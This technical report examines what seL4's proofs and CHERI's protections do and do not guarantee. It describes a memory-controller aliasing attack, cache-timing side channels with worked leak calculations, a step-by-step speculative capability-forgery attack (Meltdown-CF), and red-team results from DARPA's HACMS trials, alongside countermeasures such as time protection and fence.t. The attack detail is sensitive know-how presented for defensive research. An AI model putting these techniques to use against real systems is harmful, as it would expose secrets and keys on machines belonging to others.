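In August 2026, the security researcher Christopher Domas published an attack on the memory controller, which these proofs treat as fixed. After the processor has checked an access and worked out the physical address, the controller converts that address into a position in the memory chips. InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (2026) explains that some AMD processors let the kernel change this conversion while the machine is running.

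Write *d*(*p*) for the memory cell that physical address *p* normally reaches, and suppose the processor blocks access to *p*. Changing the controller's settings replaces *d* with a different conversion, *d*′. There may then be a permitted address *q* for which:

*d*′(*q*) = *d*(*p*)

Software that uses *q* passes every check and reaches the protected cell. Domas's project description, reproduced in CodeKK's *skitter-creek-bath-salts*, reports access to memory that even the kernel normally cannot reach, including the private memory of a separate security processor.

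Domas developed and tested the attack on AMD's Family 16h, the last generation for which AMD's data sheets document these settings. The data sheets show that software cannot lock the settings. Domas believes similar methods could work on other architectures, but has not demonstrated this. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) confirms the report for Families 15h and 16h, notes that an attacker must already have administrator rights, and offers no fix because the company no longer supports these chips.

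On seL4, an ordinary program could not start this attack, because it would need a capability to access the controller's settings, and N has none. But if a designer gave one to a driver, perhaps as part of a larger block of device registers, that driver could reach any memory in the machine. The proofs would not rule this out, because they assume that an address always refers to the same memory cell. seL4 also has no integrity theorem for x86, the architecture these chips use.

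CHERI would similarly limit who can change the settings, because software needs a capability to reach them. It would not limit the damage after a change, because software with a valid capability for *q* would pass all of CHERI's checks and read the contents of the protected cell. If the machine kept its tags in a separate table in memory, the change could also mix up tags and data, so ordinary data might appear to be a valid capability. These conclusions about seL4 and CHERI follow from their designs, not from experiments.

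InfoQ proposes that hardware lock the settings when the machine starts. Whether this works depends on which software does the locking. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes a related attack on a newer AMD design, where the motherboard's firmware is supposed to lock the circuits that route memory traffic. AMD's security model treats that firmware as untrusted, and a malicious version can skip the locking.

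### The faults found in seL4

Since 2009, the developers have found small defects in every class of kernel code that the proofs leave out, according to the seL4 Foundation. The defects include wrong assumptions about hardware and compilers, and errors in the boot code. The release notes from July 2024 to July 2026 list seven security-relevant faults. *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) lists one of them, and the notes for version 15.0.0 list none.

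| Fixed in | Fault | Worst effect | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 (2024) | Interrupts for virtual processors on multicore Arm | System crash | Unverified configuration |
| 13.0.0 (2024) | Cache operation on a page without write access, 64-bit Arm | System crash | Unverified configuration |
| 13.0.0 (2024) | Zeros left in the cache, Arm | Old data stays readable | Cache management, covered by an assumption |
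| 14.0.0 (2025) | Records of virtual processors, x86 | System crash | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 (2026) | Failed switch to a guest system, x86 | Attacker's code runs in the kernel | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 (2026) | Cache operation on an unmapped page, 32-bit Arm | System crash | Cache management, covered by an assumption |
| 16.0.0 (2026) | Register handling between programs, Arm hypervisor | One program changes another's register | Context switching, covered by an assumption |

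None of these faults was in verified code, even though there is far more of it than assembly and boot code. Several were also old, and the crash on 32-bit Arm affected every earlier version. When the developers fixed a similar crash on 64-bit Arm in 2024, they stated that 32-bit Arm was not affected. That was true of the particular fault, but expert review missed a related one for another two years.

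Most of the faults let an attacker stop the system but not take it over. In a mailing-list discussion started by Hugo V.C. (2024), the developer Indan Zupancic explained that two of the 2024 bugs let a program with certain capabilities halt the machine, which those capabilities should not allow. The x86 fault from 2026 was worse because a malicious guest system, working with the program that manages it, could run its own code in the kernel and so remove every boundary on the machine.

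While working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, Ryan Barry found a less serious bug in which the kernel could sometimes undo a change to a virtual machine's timer settings. Another developer, Alison Felizzi, found it independently. The C code for this configuration already had a correctness proof. The most likely explanations are that the specification contained the same mistake or that the fault involved hardware behaviour outside the model. Refinement cannot detect the first kind of error.

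### The logic and the proof checker

The developers list two more assumptions separately because they concern mathematics rather than the machine. The first is that higher-order logic, the system of rules behind the proofs, is consistent. If it were inconsistent, one could prove both a statement and its opposite, and from that contradiction any other statement, so a proof that seL4 is correct would mean nothing. But mathematicians have studied this logic for decades, and the developers remark that an inconsistency would cause much more serious problems in mathematics than the loss of one kernel's proof.

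The second assumption is that Isabelle/HOL has checked the proofs correctly. Isabelle's small core checks every step, so a bug in a proof-search tool normally leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem. Isabelle can also export a proof for a separate, small program to check. An error in the core would matter only if the seL4 proofs contained a false step that happened to trigger it.

The seL4 developers therefore advise anyone with doubts to check the assumptions about code and hardware first. The recorded faults support this advice. They include mistakes in cache management and context switching, but no one has traced any of them to Isabelle.

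People can also misunderstand what a correct theorem claims. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, spent about a week studying seL4's main theorem before he understood it well enough to teach it in two lectures. In 2018, they also found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

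## Leaks through timing and the processor changes that would close them

On the signing device, seL4's confidentiality theorem rules out leaks from the logger L's private archive to the network component N through stored data, but N can still get information about the archive by timing its own code.

N and L run on the same core and share its data cache. Suppose the cache has room for 512 blocks of 64 bytes, called lines. Reading a line takes 4 cycles if it is in the cache and 44 if it is not. K, the key store, is idle.

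1. At the end of its turn, N reads a 32-kilobyte buffer of its own, which fills the cache.
2. L searches its archive for a name. If the name is there, L reads a long record, which pushes 100 of N's lines out of the cache. If not, L pushes out only 10.
3. On its next turn, N reads the buffer again and times the read.

If every line were still in the cache, the read would take 512 × 4 = 2,048 cycles. Each missing line adds 40, so N measures 6,048 cycles if the name is in the archive and 2,448 if it is not.

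A side channel is a path by which information leaks through effects such as timing rather than through permitted communication. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) reproduced a known side-channel attack on the encryption program GnuPG. A spy program on one core watched a cache that it shared with GnuPG, which ran on another core. GnuPG left a longer gap between two steps of its calculation when a bit of the secret key was 1, so the spy could read the key from the gaps.

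The leak is faster if an attacker controls both programs and L chooses how many lines to use. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, measured 1.6 bits per round on an unprotected processor running seL4. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in under a third of a second if the two programs alternate and each program runs for one millisecond at a time.

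### Why the theorem does not rule this out

In the confidentiality theorem's model, the device's state excludes the contents of the cache, and N has no clock to time a read. The theorem is true because N reads the same bytes from the buffer whatever L has done. On the real machine N also gets the same bytes, but how long the read takes can depend on what L has done.

Ge and colleagues write that the proof covers all state that the kernel touches, but not state that the kernel doesn't track. Running domains on a fixed schedule doesn't help either, because it doesn't hide what L left in the cache.

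The microarchitecture consists of the internal parts of a processor that affect speed but do not appear in its instruction-set architecture. It includes the cache, the TLB, and branch predictors that guess where a program will go next. Any of these parts can leak information if one program's activity changes another's speed.

### Dividing, resetting and waiting

Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms that Ge and colleagues built into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel must either divide each shared part of the microarchitecture between domains or reset it at every domain switch, and the switch must take a fixed time.

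Large caches can be divided by "colouring". A block's physical address determines which group of slots in the cache it may occupy. Pages therefore fall into classes, or colours, and pages of different colours never compete for the same slots. For a cache of size *S* with *w* slots in each group, and pages of size *P*:

number of colours = *S* / (*w* × *P*)

The Arm processor in the experiments had a 1-megabyte second-level (L2) cache with 16 slots per group, which gives 16 colours for 4-kilobyte pages. On seL4, the Init Task can sort the untyped memory by colour and give each domain its own colours. Page tables and other kernel objects come from the same memory, so they automatically get their domain's colours.

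The kernel's own code must be coloured too. When only user memory was coloured, a sender could still transmit 395 bits per second by choosing which kernel calls to make, because each call left different traces in the cache. Giving each domain its own copy of the kernel made the leak negligible.

Colouring leaves each domain with only part of the cache. With half the cache, most test programs on Arm slowed by less than 1%, though one slowed by 6.5%. On x86, most slowed by less than 2%. Domains also cannot share pages, even read-only ones, so the system may need more memory. Support for several kernels made messages between programs about 14% slower on Arm but had almost no effect on x86.

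The small first-level (L1) caches inside each core cannot be coloured. A 32-kilobyte cache with eight slots per group has only one colour. The kernel has to flush (empty) these caches at each domain switch, along with the TLB and the branch predictors. In the worst case, flushing and refilling the L1 caches took 27 microseconds on x86 and 45 on Arm, less than half a percent of a 10-millisecond turn. Doing the same for all levels of cache took 0.5 milliseconds on x86 and 1.15 on Arm, or 5% and 11.5% of such a turn.

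Flushing creates its own leak because the processor must first write any changed data back to memory, so the more L has written, the longer N waits. On Arm, this delay alone leaked 1.4 bits per round. The kernel therefore pads the switch by waiting until a fixed time has passed, long enough for the slowest possible flush. In the design described in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the system's designer sets this time for each domain. Padding to about 60 microseconds slowed test programs by 0.2% to 0.7%.

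Interrupts can also carry information. L could set a timer to go off during N's turn, and N would notice the interruption. The kernel therefore blocks all device interrupts except those that belong to the current domain.

### Which leaks closed on x86 and Arm

Ge and colleagues tested these mechanisms on an Intel Haswell processor and an Arm Cortex-A9. For each shared part, a sender encoded random values and a receiver timed its own code. They calculated how much the timings revealed about the values, in thousandths of a bit per round. Random noise makes this figure positive even if nothing leaks, so they also shuffled the data to find the highest figure that noise alone would plausibly produce. The table gives this limit in brackets.

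| Shared part | x86, unprotected | x86, time protection | Arm, unprotected | Arm, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
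| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

On Arm, every result fell within the noise. On x86, the L2 cache still leaked about 50 thousandths of a bit per round, even with colouring. The researchers suspected the prefetcher, which loads data a program is likely to need next. Turning it off cut the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above the noise limit of 4.1. The L1 instruction cache also leaked a tiny amount, probably because x86 had no instruction for flushing that cache alone. The kernel had to push out old contents by running through a long series of jumps, and whether this works depends on replacement rules that Intel does not publish.

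These tests can show that a particular attack found no leak, but not that no leak exists. They also exclude programs on different cores that signal to each other by slowing down the memory bus, which the researchers thought current hardware probably could not prevent.

Later work found more gaps. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that x86 and two Arm platforms had no way to flush many parts of the core. Some of these parts could not be switched off either, so no kernel could have closed the leaks through them.

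### An instruction that resets the core

An instruction-set architecture is a contract between hardware and software that doesn't specify how long instructions take. Ge and colleagues wanted a new contract that would let software divide or reset everything that affects timing. Researchers at ETH Zürich and UNSW Sydney tried this on RISC-V because anyone can extend it. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) introduced `fence.t`, the "temporal fence", an instruction that keeps the timing of later code from depending on what ran before it.

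Finding everything that needed resetting proved hard. Wistoff and colleagues compared several methods on CVA6, a RISC-V core that executes instructions in order. Without protection, its L1 data cache leaked 1.629 bits per round, and existing instructions reduced this only to 1.165 bits. A version of `fence.t` that flushed the caches, TLB and branch predictors reduced it to 0.0107 bits, still above the noise limit of 0.0016. Some of the remaining leak came from the pseudo-random number generator that chooses which cache line to replace.

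The researchers then reset this circuit and others like it, but a leak of 248 sometimes appeared. The reset signal reached different parts at different times, so a part that still held old information could pass it to one that had already been reset.

The final version, Microreset, clears everything in the core except a short list of items that programs need, such as their registers, and holds the reset signal for 16 cycles. This brought the leak below the noise limit. If a designer leaves a needed item off the list, the processor loses data, which is much easier to notice than a leak.

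`fence.t` also pads the switch time. Without padding, flushing increased the leak, and the length of the switch revealed almost 8 bits per round. The slowest switch took 21,755 cycles, of which writing the cache back to memory took 18,646, so a more thorough reset adds almost no time. At 1 gigahertz and 1,000 switches per second, the total overhead is about 2.1%, or 0.3% with a cache that sends every write to memory immediately. The extra circuitry enlarges the core by less than half a percent.

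Faster processors execute instructions out of order and have much more hidden state. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapt the instruction to one such core, the OpenC910, and report full protection with a 1.0% loss of performance.

The same collaboration built Cheshire, a RISC-V platform based on CVA6 that combines `fence.t` with a partitionable last-level cache, the large cache between the core and main memory. Colouring divides a cache only into equal parts at fixed positions, which wastes memory. On Cheshire, the kernel can choose the size of each part and flush one part without affecting the others. Few figures are available for this cache's overhead. *ISA Support for Hardware Resource Partitioning in RISC-V* (Wistoff, Balas and colleagues) reports low overhead for a general partitioning scheme in preliminary results, but lists the last-level cache among the components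 still to be evaluated.

Programs in different domains also need to communicate without opening a new timing channel. In *A Usable System Model for Time Protection*, Sethu developed shared memory for this purpose on Cheshire, but concluded that a more efficient version would need new hardware or a different way of dividing the cache.

### How far the proof has got

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) turns the question of timing into one about stored information, so its proof does not depend on how long each instruction takes, which manufacturers rarely disclose. Suppose a step by N takes time *f*(*m*), where *m* is everything that affects its speed and *f* is unknown. If L cannot change *m*, it cannot change *f*(*m*) either. The proof therefore only has to show that *m* is the same at the start of N's turn, whatever L did.

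*seL4 Research Update* (Heiser, 2022) says this requires the kernel to flush everything it does not divide, ensure that the cache is in the same state at each access to shared data, and end the padding at the right moment. For the last requirement, the model needs only a clock that counts upwards. If the previous turn ended at *T* and the slowest switch takes *W*, the kernel must stop waiting as soon as the clock reaches *T* + *W*.

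By October 2022, the team had stated the isolation property in Isabelle, proved it for a high-level model, and begun connecting this result to the proofs about seL4. That work was still under way in September 2026. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with time protection?*, reports that a new approach to one key part, which reaches down to the C code, removed the main reason the changes kept breaking seL4's existing proofs. But there is still no theorem that the kernel enforces time protection.

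A finished proof would apply only to processors with suitable reset and partitioning instructions. The team could not verify some of the software substitutes for older processors without an exact model of how each cache replaces its contents. Owners of ordinary x86 and Arm machines would therefore gain little from the proof until manufacturers add the missing instructions.

### Speculation on CHERI processors

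A reset that takes about 22,000 cycles is practical a thousand times a second, but not at every call between CHERI compartments, which should take fewer than a hundred cycles. Compartments in one program also share an address space, which makes them more exposed to speculative-execution attacks.

When a processor reaches a branch whose condition depends on a slow read from memory, it guesses the outcome and continues. If the guess was wrong, it undoes the changes to registers and memory, but any data it loaded stays in the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker induces a wrong guess that makes the processor read a secret and then load a cache line whose position depends on that secret. The attacker then finds the line by timing memory accesses and infers the secret from its position.

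CHERI's rules describe what instructions do once they complete, so they do not automatically restrict work that the processor later discards. Fuchs (2025), in *Toward transient-execution attack mitigations on CHERI*, studied this on CHERI-Toooba, an experimental out-of-order RISC-V processor. All four main types of Spectre attack worked on it, though CHERI limited the type that makes a processor skip a bounds check, because the capability's own bounds still applied.

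Fuchs also demonstrated an attack specific to CHERI, called Meltdown-CF, for "capability forgery". If K's document parser were a compartment with no capability for the signing key, an attacker in the parser could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker writes 128 bits of ordinary data that describe a capability for the key.
2. The attacker reaches a branch that the processor will guess wrongly and that takes a long time to resolve.
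3. After the wrong guess, an instruction for building capabilities adds a validity tag to the data. The parser has no right to do this, but the processor passes on the result before it has finished checking.
4. The parser reads part of the key through the forged capability and loads a cache line that depends on its value.
5. The processor discovers the wrong guess and discards the forged capability, but the cache line remains.

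In Fuchs's test, the attack read 1.4 bytes per second without errors on a reconfigurable chip at only 50 megahertz. A commercial processor with the same flaw would probably leak much faster. The attack is consistent with CHERI's monotonicity theorems because the forged capability never becomes part of the state defined by the instruction set.

*Safe Speculation for CHERI* (Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues, 2024) proposed a contract for hardware designers to prevent such attacks. Under it, a processor may access memory, even speculatively, only through capabilities that the program could legitimately reach. Random tests found five kinds of instruction that broke this rule on CHERI-Toooba.

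Clearing the tag of an invalid result immediately, instead of raising an exception later, fixed the instructions that forged or widened capabilities. This change did not measurably slow programs, and the draft RISC-V standard for CHERI includes it. Morello already worked this way. For jumps, the solution was to have the processor assume that the bounds on the running code stay the same and start again if they change. This slowed programs by 3.43% on average, compared with 10.7% for Morello's method, which gives weaker protection.

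The contract does not stop every Spectre attack. A processor may still read an outdated value from memory that the program is allowed to use, or jump to the wrong permitted function. Fuchs has not proved that the contract prevents all the leaks it is meant to prevent. *Transient-execution attacks on the CHERI Morello platform* (Henes, Muench and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two types of Spectre attack on Morello and reports that programs which make full use of capabilities gain protection from them.

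An attacker in one compartment can also train the branch predictors to mislead the processor when another compartment runs. On Morello, an instruction that makes the processor wait for earlier work to finish can take up to 94 cycles, longer than the compartment switch. Fuchs instead proposes storing a compartment number in every capability, so that the processor can keep each compartment's predictions separate. A prototype showed no measurable slowdown, but its hardware checks were off during that test because no software supported them yet. Nobody has tested whether the design stops real attacks.

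Even perfect separation would not protect K from speculation in its own code. K has a valid capability for the key, so if the processor guesses wrong while running K's code, it could leave traces of the key in the cache without breaking the contract. Cryptographic programmers already protect secrets by avoiding branches and memory addresses that depend on them, which is called constant-time programming, but speculation can undermine this protection. *SCHERI* (2026) aims for a CHERI processor that provably preserves it during speculation.

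## From a verified kernel to a secure system

Suppose the signing device leaked nothing through timing and met every assumption behind seL4's proofs. An attacker who took over N, the network component, could not read the signing key but could still get a forged payment order signed without breaking the access policy. The policy allows N to send documents to K, the key store, and K signs whatever it receives.

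K could refuse any document that arrives without a valid request from a known client. But the device's security would then depend on the code in K that checks these requests, which no theorem about seL4 covers, and on the cryptography they use.

The policy can also be wrong. Suppose the designer lets N send search requests to L, the logger, so that clients can look up their past signatures. L can read K's log page, which lists every client's documents. If L does not check who is asking, one client can read another's records. The theorems still hold, because the designer's policy allows information to flow from K to L and from L to N. Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta made the general point that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability" in a 2026 keynote, according to the abstract published by the seL4 Foundation.

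### The HACMS trials

In the 2010s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to study whether a verified kernel helps in practice. It used a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. Each aircraft had a flight computer to control it and a mission computer to run the camera and communicate with the ground.

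*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA hired professional attackers, a "red team", and gave them six weeks with the original vehicles, their source code and their documentation. The team took over the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour.

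Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of how they rebuilt the mission computer:

1. They moved all the existing software, including Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself, because an attacker who broke into any part could still reach the rest.
2. They split the software into one virtual machine for communication with the ground and another for the camera, and added a small component to share the network connection.
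3. They rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management software to run directly on seL4, using Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux, and they assumed that attackers could take it over.

The red team returned after each phase of the programme. The table combines the published accounts of its main tests.

| Test | What the attackers started with | Time | Result |
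|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Source code and documentation | Six weeks | Took over both aircraft |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | The same, with remote access only | Six weeks | Could not break in |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus full control of the Linux virtual machine | Six weeks | Could disrupt the camera software but not leave the virtual machine |
| Final flight, helicopter | Malicious camera software and an infected USB device | One flight | Affected some subsystems but not safe flight |

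In the final flight, in February 2017, the camera software tried to divert the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. A safety pilot was on board but never touched the controls. The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, lists no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components.

The phase 2 test is the most informative about seL4. The quadcopter did not yet use seL4 in phase 1, so its success came from memory-safe code and strict checks on incoming messages. In phase 2, the attackers started with administrator rights on the machine they wanted to control, so they could skip the hardest part of a normal attack. Even so, the test involved one team working for six weeks. DARPA (2025) adds that nobody has hacked the system since, and DARPA's *HACMS* mentions a failed attempt at the hacker conference DEF CON, but neither indicates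 how many people have tried.

The trial also left several kinds of attack out of scope:

- The attackers could not touch the aircraft, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly.
- The designers treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one to crash, so the trial did not test what a stolen identity could do.
- Attackers can always jam a radio link, so the designers promised only that commands would take effect if they arrived.
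- The designers assumed that nobody could break the cryptography or guess a key.

Some of the protection came from ordinary checks rather than the kernel. An attacker in the camera's virtual machine was allowed to send data to the mission manager, which had to recognise when that data was false. Ivory made the mission manager memory-safe, but nobody had proved its checks correct. In phase 3, the engineers added a monitor, which they proved correct, that overrides any other software if the helicopter is about to leave its permitted area. The monitor limits the damage from a bad command, whatever its source.

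The proofs don't support DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The quadcopter ran Linux in a virtual machine on a 32-bit Arm processor. For that configuration, seL4 had a proof that its code was correct but no integrity theorem. The helicopter's mission computer originally had an x86 processor, so if Boeing kept it, no integrity theorem applied there either. The argument connecting the kernel's properties to the safety of the whole aircraft was also informal.

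Later projects have taken a similar approach. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports running its existing software for a multi-drone surveillance mission in a virtual machine on seL4, in a simulation that included real hardware. This corresponds to the first step of the helicopter's rebuild.

### The gap between the specification and the manual

To go further than HACMS and prove that K itself is correct, a researcher needs to know exactly what each kernel call does. The usual notation is a Hoare triple:

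{*P*} *f* {*Q*}

This means that if *P* is true before *f* runs, *Q* is true when *f* returns. At a workshop in Lisbon in July 2026, Sison explained that nobody had proved such triples for seL4's calls. The correctness proof shows that the C code matches the abstract specification, but no proof connected that specification to the reference manual, which describes in English what each call does.

Sison's main example is `seL4_Recv`, which a program can use to wait for a signal from another program. In simplified form, a programmer would expect this:

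{the caller may receive signals from *n*} `seL4_Recv(n)` {a signal from *n* has arrived, and the kernel has changed nothing else that the caller relies on}

If a signal is already there, the kernel returns it immediately. Even this case needed new proofs, because the existing ones were not specific enough about what changes and what stays the same. If there is no signal, the call has three parts:

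1. The caller enters the kernel, which marks it as waiting and runs another program.
2. Other programs make any number of kernel calls, and interrupts may arrive.
3. One of those programs sends a signal to *n*, and the kernel wakes the caller.

The correctness proof covers each of these visits to the kernel separately. To the caller, they are a single call, so the triple has to cover all of them together, however many there are. None of them may disturb anything the waiting caller relies on. Sison found no earlier proof about any operating-system kernel that did this for a call that waits for another program. The closest was in the CertiKOS project, for a call that waits for input or output. By July, Sison's proofs were almost complete for some important cases.

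A serious mistake in `seL4_Recv` is unlikely, because programs use it constantly and someone would probably have noticed. A mistake that appears only under rare combinations of events could more easily go unnoticed, and refinement cannot detect it if the specification and the code share it. Until someone closes the gap, any proof about K must also assume that the kernel's calls work as K's developer understands them.

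### Building a system from a checked description

seL4 is not easy to use, even for a designer who understands every call. The mission computer on the HACMS quadcopter had tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many for a person to set up reliably by hand. The Microkit, a framework for seL4, hides most of this work. It treats N, K and L as three "protection domains", each handling one event at a time. The designer lists the domains, their shared memory and their communication channels in a system description file, and the Microkit's tools generate the necessary kernel calls.

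Researchers have proved parts of the path from this file to the running system. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) automatically verifies the translation into capDL. A loader then sets up the system from the capDL description. According to the seL4 Foundation's *capDL Loader*, a theorem guarantees that the resulting system contains only the objects and capabilities in that description, apart from some that stay unused in the loader's own table. As of 2018, this theorem covered a precise model of the loader but not its code.

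For each layout, CAmkES, the older framework that HACMS used, can also produce a proof that the generated capabilities connect two components exactly where the designer's diagram does. An engineer can then analyse the diagram instead of the thousands of capabilities.

Weibel and colleagues also verified the Microkit's library, the code that waits for events and passes them to the right function in each program. But that proof assumes Hoare triples for seL4's calls, so it leaves open the gap that Sison is trying to close. Trustworthy Systems' *Verifying seL4 Microkit-based systems* still lists a suitable description of the kernel as missing from the chain of proofs.

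LionsOS uses the Microkit to build a complete operating system from many small programs. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, designed it to make verification easier but left the verification itself for later. Earlier research on seL4 had found that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If a specification of size *s* can be split into *n* equal parts that researchers can verify separately, the total effort is proportional to:

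*n* × (*s*/*n*)² = *s*²/*n*

Ten parts would need a tenth of the effort, although this ignores the work of proving that they fit together.

The design also reduces how much code must be correct. In a LionsOS payment terminal, about 3,100 lines are trusted. Another 66,000 lines, including the software for network protocols and remote files, run inside the programs that use them and cannot break the isolation between programs. In tests on an Arm board, LionsOS used less than half as much processor time as Linux for the same network traffic, even though it switches between many small programs, which can slow a system down.

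Proofs about separate programs still have to add up to a result about the whole system. Zhao (2026), in *Mechanising Local Rely-Guarantee Reasoning over the seL4 Trace Monad*, developed a method for this in Isabelle. Each program's proof relies on a condition *R* about what the other programs do to shared memory, and guarantees a condition *G* about what its own program does. To combine two programs, one has to show that each keeps to what the other relies on:

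*G*₁ ⇒ *R*₂ and *G*₂ ⇒ *R*₁

In Zhao's example, one program produces numbers no greater than 10, another passes on only those that are not negative, and a third records them. The combined theorem is that every recorded number lies between 0 and 10, which no single program guarantees. The example is tiny, and Zhao names more realistic systems as future work.

### Verified drivers

Drivers are an obvious place to start verifying real components. According to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025), they account for most of the 1,057 Linux flaws reported from 2018 to 2022. Zhao and colleagues created Pancake, a language simpler than C, and used it to write and verify a LionsOS driver for a common network device. The driver has 411 lines of code, and verifying it took another 1,247 lines of annotations and models of the device and neighbouring software.

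A team member with no previous verification experience did the work in about three months. An automatic tool checks the finished driver in 20 minutes on a laptop. The driver uses about 10% more processor time than the C version, which hardly affects the system as a whole.

The proof shows that the driver gives the device only permitted commands, follows the rules for exchanging data with the rest of LionsOS, and passes on the address and length of each packet unchanged. It does not show that an address is safe for the device to write to. A separate LionsOS component called a virtualiser works out these addresses. If a faulty virtualiser supplied the address of the signing key, the verified driver would pass it on, and only an IOMMU could stop the device from overwriting the key.

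Zhao and colleagues also trust the automatic checker and the unverified program that translates Pancake for it. Pancake's compiler has a correctness proof, but the proof does not yet fully cover drivers that other programs can call repeatedly.

The device model is another weak point, because manufacturers' data sheets are often wrong or incomplete. According to the seL4 Foundation, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney is deriving models from the devices' circuit designs rather than data sheets. This requires access to those designs, which most manufacturers keep secret.

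Most existing drivers are in C, and rewriting them all would take too long. In the same collection, Michal Podhradsky of Galois describes using a tool called CN to verify an existing C driver for a deployed system. The team had to replace the seL4 calls with stand-ins and write minimal specifications for them, so this project too had to make its own assumptions about the kernel's behaviour.

### Running CHERI programs on seL4

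CHERI could limit the damage from bugs in unverified components. If a document was too long for K's buffer, the processor would stop K, and another program could restart it. seL4 would keep K's memory separate from N's, even if N contained old code that did not use CHERI.

seL4 and CHERI capabilities do not fit together naturally, because seL4 keeps its capabilities in kernel tables while programs hold CHERI capabilities directly. *Experience of running hybrid CHERI userspace on seL4* (2023) describes an early project for Arm's Morello board whose developers considered mapping one kind onto the other but decided against it. They got programs that mix CHERI capabilities with ordinary pointers to run on seL4. MCA Ltd's *sel4 on CHERI / Morello* reports another port, which could handle capability errors but ran only a few recompiled libraries and example programs.

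On both Morello and RISC-V, the current version, CHERI-seL4, can run programs in which every pointer is a capability. According to the University of Cambridge's *CHERI-seL4*, programs that run directly on the kernel get bounds checks and unforgeable pointers, but they do not yet have compartments or protection against use of freed memory because the supporting software is missing. Guest operating systems such as CheriBSD can use all of CHERI's features.

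In a demonstration on Morello, CHERI-seL4 ran CheriBSD and a CHERI version of Linux side by side in separate virtual machines. Guzairov and colleagues found that, despite CHERI's protections, malicious code on both systems can obtain capabilities it should not have, either through a flaw in the software that links programs to their libraries or by searching memory for them. If seL4 works correctly, it should confine such an attack to one virtual machine.

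CHERI-seL4 is not formally verified and is not part of the main version of seL4. The CHERI Alliance has released a prototype that makes only small changes to the kernel and leaves it unchanged when CHERI is switched off. For now, designers therefore have to choose between a verified kernel and one that supports memory-safe C programs.

### Boundaries between machines

Neither seL4 nor CHERI can protect a message once it leaves the machine. A processor can reject a forged capability because it controls how programs create capabilities. But anyone could have sent a message that arrives over a network, so the receiver needs cryptography to check where it came from. In the HACMS aircraft, an attacker who controlled the network component could change packets or insert new ones, but the cryptography component would reject them.

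That protection depends on mathematical problems being hard to solve, which nobody has proved. For example, if K signs documents with the widely used RSA method, its public key contains a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes:

*n* = *p* × *q*

Anyone who can work out *p* and *q* can calculate the private key. If *n* is 3,233, a few divisions are enough to find 53 × 61. For numbers with hundreds of digits, no one has published a fast factoring method for ordinary computers, or proved that none exists. A proof that any public-key method is secure would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is a famous open problem. Shared secret keys can give provably perfect secrecy, but only if the key is as long as all the messages combined and is never reused.

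Formal verification can remove mistakes from cryptographic code. Fisher and colleagues list a verified implementation of two standard functions, SHA-256 and HMAC, with 14,400 lines of proof for 407 lines of code. But even a perfect implementation will have any weakness that exists in the functions themselves.

An RSA key is harder to break when *n* is longer. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number, and experts generally consider 1,024-bit keys within reach of well-funded attackers. If K used such a key, an attacker could calculate the private key without access to the signing device. Most systems now use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which are much harder to break.

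A mathematical breakthrough could be more dangerous than faster computers, because longer keys might not protect against it. K's designer could prepare for such a breakthrough by making the signing method replaceable, but K would then need a way to verify that an update is genuine. If it relied on a signature made with the old method, an attacker who had broken that method could install their own code.

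## How AI systems write proofs about software

Proving K, the signing device's key store, correct by hand would be slow and expensive. The best measure of the effort is seL4, whose developers had by 2009 spent about 20 person-years on 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof for a kernel with 8,700 lines of C. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) converts this to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day per line of code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the proof covered only 7,500 of the kernel's lines, so the figure is nearer 27 lines of proof per line of verified code.

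According to 2009 slides from NICTA, the research organisation where the seL4 team then worked, the kernel proof took 12 person-years and general frameworks took another 10. The slides' estimate for repeating the proof on a second kernel is 6 person-years, about the effort needed to build a similar kernel by conventional methods. Excluding the one-off tools and libraries, designing, writing and verifying seL4 cost less than $400 per line, according to *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016).

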